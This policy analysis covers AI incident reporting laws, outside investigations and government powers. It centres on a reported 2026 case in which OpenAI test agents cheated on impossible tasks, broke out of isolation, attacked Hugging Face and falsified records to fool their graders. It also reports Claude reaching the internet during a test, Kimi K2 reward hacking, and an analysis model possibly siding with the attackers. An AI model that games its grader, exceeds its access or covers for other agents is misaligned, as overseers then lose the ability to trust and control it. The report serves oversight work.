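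Incident databases built from news reports miss most incidents inside AI developers. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim announced it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no news article for a database to collect.

### What developers must report by law

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that no journalist has heard of. The table lists the main reporting duties for AI developers in the United States and Europe.

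| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
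| New York's RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new state office | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay; under the code of practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
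| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | National authorities | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The exact deadlines for general-purpose models come from the EU's voluntary code of practice. Developers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to come under the Act in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July postponed their duties. The amendments set two new dates, the later one for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

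The EU definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses, so the hospital in the example would have nothing to report unless a later patient received the injection.

A deadline that starts at discovery also does little to make developers find incidents sooner. Anthropic didn't discover until August that Claude had reached the internet during a test in January. Even if the law had required a report, the 15-day reporting period would have started only in August. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore has less to report than one that monitors them well.

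### California's narrow definition

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

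The second item applies only above the law's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth item covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. A thief could therefore copy the weights of a leading model without triggering the duty to report, as long as nobody had been hurt. A company that has signed the European code would have five days to report the same theft.

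California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth item could have applied. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their confinement, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The developer decides first whether an incident meets the threshold, and it has little reason to report a doubtful case.

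The first version of New York's RAISE Act set an even higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version copied California's definition, so its shorter reporting deadline applies to the same small set of events.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI proposed amending the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such incidents would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost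 and delays to frontier research", and reports an expert's view that similar rules could hold back smaller competitors. These concerns are a reason to scale the monitoring to the size of the company or the power of its models. They are a weaker objection to requiring a company to report a break-in it already knows about, because reporting costs far less.

State politicians have made broader proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom's plan of November 2026 calls for expanded incident reporting, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. Neither proposal was law at that point. The lower threshold alone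 would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, so the duty to report a loss of control may matter more.

### Who can read California's reports

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure website, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. Under the law, reports include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This is enough information to identify a case worth pursuing, but not to explain it. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

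The law exempts the reports from California's public-records act, so journalists cannot demand copies. The exemption makes sense because a report may describe a weakness the company has not fixed, and companies will be less candid if they expect their reports to be published. But it also keeps other developers, who may have the same weakness, from learning about it. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets. The law does not require anyone to warn the companies that could suffer the same failure.

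From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and combined. With so few developers and such a narrow definition, there may be only two or three cases a year, and a summary vague enough to hide the companies may also hide what happened. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing went wrong, the developers failed to notice, or the events fell outside the definition. Cal OES could make the summary more useful by describing the types of failure and the repairs that worked, which it can often do without identifying the developer.

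*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with twelve co-authors, argues that California will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. It treats how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Its authors are well placed to know, but not all are detached, because one has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

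Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor, because small harms can add up and an event that looks trivial to one company may be part of a pattern. But somebody has to read all those reports. To reduce the burden, Sidhu and colleagues suggest asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably know, such as the system, the type of harm and a suspected cause. The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and send details later under the same reference number. This would suit AI well, because a company may need weeks to work out why a model acted as it did, and would have to guess if it were required to give the cause on the first day.

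### How aviation's confidential system works

Aviation has a third way to collect reports, without relying on the news or a legal duty. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

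The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA understands aircraft and has no power to punish pilots. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with the FAA's money. A report goes through these stages:

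1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA an account of something unsafe, such as a misheard instruction.
2. Experienced aviation analysts read the report and look for urgent hazards. They may phone the reporter to ask for details.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details from the account.
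4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA cannot force them to act.
5. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

The FAA generally may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the same violation in another way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days and had no FAA violations on record for the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The policy therefore protects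 people who report honest mistakes that ended safely, which would otherwise go unreported.

ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Other countries have set up similar systems, and NASA now runs one for American railways. Nobody can say how many crashes ASRS has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports don't measure how often things go wrong. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file, because the report may prevent a suspension, while one who sees a badly lit taxiway may not bother. A better test of ASRS is whether it finds hazards that other sources miss, and voluntary reports can do that even if they are a poor sample.

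### Why it is hard to copy for AI

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses to detect danger, and that this practice is not widely used for AI. A system for reporting near misses might have limited the damage from Irregular's accidental internet connection, because if someone had noticed a test reaching a real website and reported it early, all three affected developers could have been warned. But nobody noticed, so a place to send reports would not have been enough on its own.

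Near misses can be harder to notice in AI than in aviation. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, but an AI agent's near miss may be a few lines in a transcript that no person has read, among several hundred million others. A system for reporting AI near misses would have to combine reports from people with automated searches, and someone would have to check the false alarms from those searches.

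The offer of immunity would also need to change. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and instead fear that their employer will dismiss them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A regulator cannot waive those penalties, so legislation would have to restrain the employer. A company might want a separate promise that regulators would not use its voluntary reports against it. That promise should have limits like the FAA's, or a developer could report a reckless decision to escape the consequences.

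Removing names from an aviation incident report protects the pilot because thousands of others fly similar routes. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual training run may identify the company, and even the team, to anyone in the field. Removing enough detail to prevent this could also remove the lesson. The body that receives the report could keep the full account secret and publish only the weakness and the remedy, sometimes after a delay or together with similar cases. Other developers would then have to trust a summary they could not check.

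It is also unclear who would receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. The receiving body would need technical skill and secure computers, and it would have to lack the power to punish people who report. A government testing institute such as CAISI has some of these qualities. But it needs developers' permission to test their models, so staff at those companies might doubt that it would protect them if doing so put its access at risk. An independent nonprofit with legal protection for its files might win more trust, if it did not also sell its services to developers.

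Other countries offer few examples to follow. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), compares 24 countries' preparations, using public information up to the end of August. The results suggest that governments are better prepared to monitor risks than to share what they learn. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, and about 40% had them for emergency response and learning from incidents afterwards. Around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing warnings and cases across borders and holding joint exercises.

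The comparison measures arrangements rather than results, so a country could score well with a reporting system that nobody uses. It also combines incident reports and near misses into one indicator, so the share of countries with a working near-miss system could be much lower than a quarter. The comparison comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and its contributors include companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

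A near-miss reporting system for AI would be easier to start if it first covered a few easily recognised events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, switching off a monitor or using a password nobody gave it. Developers' employees and outside testers could both report these events, whether or not any harm followed, without having to estimate how many people might have died. The people running the reporting system could add subtler failures once they had learned how much they could publish without exposing the people who reported them.

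## What can outside investigators establish after an incident?

Reports that an AI agent left its test environment seldom explain why, so finding out takes an investigation. The best-documented investigation by outsiders concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents it had meant to isolate worked together to cheat on the test, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

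### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They worked on the company's premises for six days and took no payment beyond free computing credits. According to METR, the agreement covered seven questions:

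1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI otherwise use them for?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they take steps to conceal it?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The agreement left out much of what an outsider might want to know:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
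- the extent of the security compromise;
- the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and of the repairs it planned;
- similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR had earlier proposed a fuller inquiry, which would look for causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The narrow scope was reasonable for a first look, but it kept the investigators from examining the company's own mistakes. OpenAI had also asked for the seventh question, about a test that other people had designed. That question was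 fair, because some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, but it would have been fairer to ask about the safeguards as well.

OpenAI used its right to redact. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. It also withheld details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators stated at the top of the published report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text said so. Such a statement is useful because investigators can also report that a company removed important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

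A company can also influence a report without redacting it. OpenAI commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge that some of their judgement calls were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

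### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI originally planned for two days on site. It then invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed what they could conclude.

| Visit | Main evidence available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
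| 5–6 August | The same data, with OpenAI's explanations of how it had selected the transcripts | How the agents organised themselves and reasoned about ethics, and that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | How the large projects developed, who had written almost any message, and that agents had falsified some of their own records |

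The investigators reduced the 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files, to about 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Even so, they misread some of the evidence at first. They thought one word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project stage, but learned on their third visit that it usually referred to a single agent, which had assigned work to many of the others.

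The investigators had asked for broader data after their first visit, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the data they already had because reconstructing the rest would take substantial time. In their second draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then repeated the investigators' analysis, got roughly the same 30%, and collected a much larger set of transcripts. Being free to tell readers how little they had seen probably helped the investigators get the rest of the data.

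The investigators checked the final set by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages. Another six seemed to come from agents in the set, although the exact action was missing, and they could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the set included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the message-board activity. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, the true untraced share could be as high as about 5%, so "about 95% or more" would be safer. The check also could not detect agents that never posted on the main message board. The method is still a good one for other investigators to copy, because it tests a company's assurance that it has handed over nearly everything.

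With this evidence, the investigators could answer most of their questions. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was mainly responsible. It made up about 95% of the agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol made up the rest. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused or limited their part in it, but most carried on. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

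### What the records could not show

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could ask for data but could not search the company's records themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack, so they had to infer why the model had acted as it did from what it had written at the time.

That is a serious limit, because an investigator's first reading of a model's motive can be wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often cheated on a task by building the test answers into its solution. When researchers made it write down after each step whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped cheating, which suggested that the cause was poor judgement rather than an intention to cheat. Investigators could have tried similar changes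 on OpenAI's research model, such as telling it plainly that a task might be impossible, but they would have needed a much more secure place to run it.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents were trying to fool the software they believed would grade them, not the people who might investigate them later. All the false records the investigators found were small and obvious tests. But a more ambitious forgery would have been harder to notice, and the search missed at least one forgery that the investigators already knew about.

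OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so they could have changed or deleted entries. METR thinks this is unlikely because agents had earlier tried and failed to delete messages, and had little reason to do so. An investigator who relies on computer logs would normally want a copy that the suspect could not have accessed.

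### Using AI to analyse evidence about AI

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for a team of three to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, and if the average was three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The filters that stop the model from helping with hacking got in the way at first, and OpenAI had to switch them off. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

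METR reports three kinds of problem with this analysis. The first was ordinary error. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

The second was sympathy for the attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, partly because the other attackers had approved it.

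The third was the possibility of deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies, but Cotra told Axios there was no way to confirm that there were none.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators could check a quotation against its transcript, and they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to test their own estimates. The finding that almost no agent thought of alerting a human is weaker, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol identifying every case. The count would also be low if the model had missed cases through error or because it was biased in the agents' favor.

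Investigators could measure this weakness by adding invented episodes to the transcripts and counting how many the AI found. They could also have people read a random sample in full. Using another developer's model would avoid asking a participant to judge itself, but models from different families still share many errors. Using an outside model would also mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor, unless the investigators ran a model with public weights on OpenAI's machines.

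### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the independent one. OpenAI's report drew on the investigators' work, but they had not seen its text. It was 37 pages long and the independent report was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The shorter report contains most of what the public knows about OpenAI's own failures. OpenAI describes several occasions on which it might have stopped the agents:

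- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **On 27 June**, responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **On 5 July**, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took the system offline and made repairs, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
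- **On 19 July**, another alert led OpenAI to the agents. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave the warning signs more prominence than OpenAI did. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible did not at first understand the significance of the messages between agents. This was candid, but nobody outside the company had the authority to find out who knew what, or why staff let the June test continue. The investigators also could not test OpenAI's claims about its remedies, including the claim that its models become over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they run with the instructions and software used in its products.

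The two reports appear to disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked so that they could hide their cheating. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the grading, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The reports may therefore differ partly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions out of reach would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive its grader.

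OpenAI's and METR's accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It might keep separate logs for its graders, or it might have been describing other test runs. A short joint statement explaining where and why the two disagreed would have helped readers more than simultaneous publication did.

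Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be, because both rely on OpenAI's data. Hugging Face, however, had its own records. OpenAI confirmed the connection between the two events partly because credentials found among the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report included specific code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text and omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents. The victim of an attack can therefore be a valuable check on the developer, but only for what happened in the victim's own systems.

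### What an air-accident investigator can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. It doesn't need an invitation from the airline or the manufacturer.

| | METR and Redwood inquiry | NTSB inquiry into an aircraft accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI, by agreement | The Board, which has a legal duty to investigate |
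| Who sets the scope | Both sides, with dates chosen by OpenAI | The Board |
| How investigators get evidence | They ask the company | They can inspect records and facilities, and can subpoena documents and witnesses |
| Who controls publication | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | The Board, with some legal protection for trade secrets |
| How long it takes | Four weeks from agreement to publication | Usually one to two years, with a preliminary report after about a month |
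| What follows | Nothing formal | Safety recommendations, which the Board cannot enforce |

The US National Transportation Safety Board relies on the companies it investigates. It can make a manufacturer or airline a "party" to the inquiry, and the company's engineers then help examine the wreckage and interpret the data. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The companies may propose conclusions, but the Board decides the probable cause. An AI inquiry would need a similar arrangement, because outsiders will seldom understand a developer's logs without help from the people who built the system.

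### Which limits would legal powers remove?

A body with the NTSB's powers could have examined OpenAI's safeguards, its earlier warnings and the research model's training. It could have questioned the staff who let the June test continue, and stayed until it had the data it needed. It could also have written more freely, because it would not have had to worry about being invited back.

A developer can also grant some of this by contract. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its models' unauthorised access to the internet during tests. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement. It also allowed METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are much better than OpenAI's, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

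Legal powers to investigate would help only if the law covered the incident. California decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold, so an investigating body that used the same definition would have had no reason to open a case. A broader trigger, such as AI agents entering another organisation's systems without permission, would have covered the attack.

Investigators cannot obtain records that do not exist, even with a subpoena. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB had its usual powers, but Boeing could not find any record of factory staff removing and refitting the panel. The cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. Investigators of AI incidents would need rules already in place that require developers to keep complete logs where AI agents cannot alter them,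 and to preserve a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident. Aircraft have to carry protected recorders for the same reason.

Compulsion might also make staff less willing to talk. The investigators found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but a witness under subpoena may say only what lawyers allow. In aviation, American law eases this problem by barring the use of the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI inquiries have no such rule to reassure developers, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. A similar rule for AI could still let courts use the underlying records, so that victims could prove their case.

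The amount of evidence and the difficulty of interpreting it are the hardest limits to remove by law. An investigator with a year instead of six days could check far more of the AI's work by hand, but still only a small fraction of what the agents wrote. Legal powers could at least let investigators choose which model reads the evidence and demand the computing power to run it several times.

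## What can governments compel?

A government can have five kinds of power over an AI developer: to demand information, to require an outside audit, to test a model directly, to block or withdraw a model, and to punish. Authorities often have one of these powers without the others. California, for example, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but no state law would have let California send in its own testers beforehand or make the company hire an auditor.

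| Power | European Union | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The European Commission can require documents | Congress and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue subpoenas | California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports; New York and Illinois will |
| Require an outside audit or evaluation | Companies that sign the code of practice accept outside evaluation, with exceptions | No law written for frontier AI | Illinois, from 2028 |
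| Test a model directly | The Commission, or experts it appoints | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No such power in the California, New York or Illinois laws |
| Block or withdraw a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | No general power in statute | Only by asking a court |
| Punish | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties under general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in Illinois |

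Many authorities can demand information because general laws often allow it. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The FTC did not need an AI statute because it was investigating possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects Congress to step up its inquiries in 2027 and advises AI companies to check how they retain documents. But documents contain only what somebody at the company wrote down. The FTC can obtain a developer's test results, but if the tests were poor, it will need somebody else to run better ones.

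The power to block a model is much rarer. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the federal government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two other AI safety bills through the Senate.

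A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million (3% of revenue) under EU law, but only up to $1 million (0.01% of revenue) for a first violation under Illinois law.

### Institutes that need permission

The government bodies most skilled at testing models have the least legal power. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, created CAISI within his department, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that Congress would have to pass legislation to establish the centre in law. Until it does, a later Secretary could presumably reorganise or close the centre without a congressional vote. Britain's AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory power to demand a model either, so Anthropic could decline to submit one in September.

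The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress published in June 2026, would have given CAISI legal authority and funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, did not mention CAISI. It gave similar responsibilities to a new official, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Establishing an institute in law would protect it from a change of minister, but its staff could test a model against the developer's wishes only if the law also allowed it.

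The federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 are also voluntary (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant's account that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised companies to consider leaving time for the review in their release schedules.

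A review can be voluntary in law and still be hard to refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed the order as a "de facto" licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could shut UK AISI out of American models altogether. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials apply an unpublished rule equally to companies they like and dislike.

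### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

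1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
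4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company then agreed that by 31 December it would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

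The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they need. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so the weakness of auditing a developer against its own rules applies here too. None of the commitments sets a date for finishing an audit or requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The list of deadlines names no auditors and leaves open whether an existing evaluator would count. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so if a narrow four-month pilot were enough, a company could meet the deadline without changing anything.

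The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed working with the companies instead of regulating them. According to the accord, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

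A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making one and to check that it matches what they tell Congress and regulators. If a company announced that an auditor was checking its controls when none was, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. Yet the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. He therefore oversees an investigation of two signatories while helping run a partnership with them.

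### What Europe can require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely, but it does not require outside evaluators. Companies may sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for these risks, in addition to running their own tests.

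The code excuses a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when it cannot find suitable evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but a company that offers poor terms may well get no suitable applicants.

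Signatories also agree that, after releasing a model, they will give some outside evaluators free access to its chains of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company that does not sign must persuade the Commission that it complies in another way. Meta refused to sign when the code appeared in 2025.

The AI Office does most of the Commission's work on these models, and the Commission has had strong powers over their developers since August 2026. It can demand documents. If these don't show whether a developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or further access, including to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access, supplies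 misleading information or ignores such a demand can be fined.

The Act itself provides every power except the power to require outside evaluation, which companies accept only if they sign the code. It also does not make developers wait for approval before a release, so the Commission may be examining a model that millions of people already use. The Commission's authority depends on access to the European market, so a company that kept a dangerous model for internal use in California might fall outside the Act, and one that disliked an order could withdraw the product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere. The powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them.

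### How compulsory audits reached Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. States agree less about who should check what developers publish, and proposals for compulsory audits have had less success.

California made the first attempt with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party audits. The bill would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

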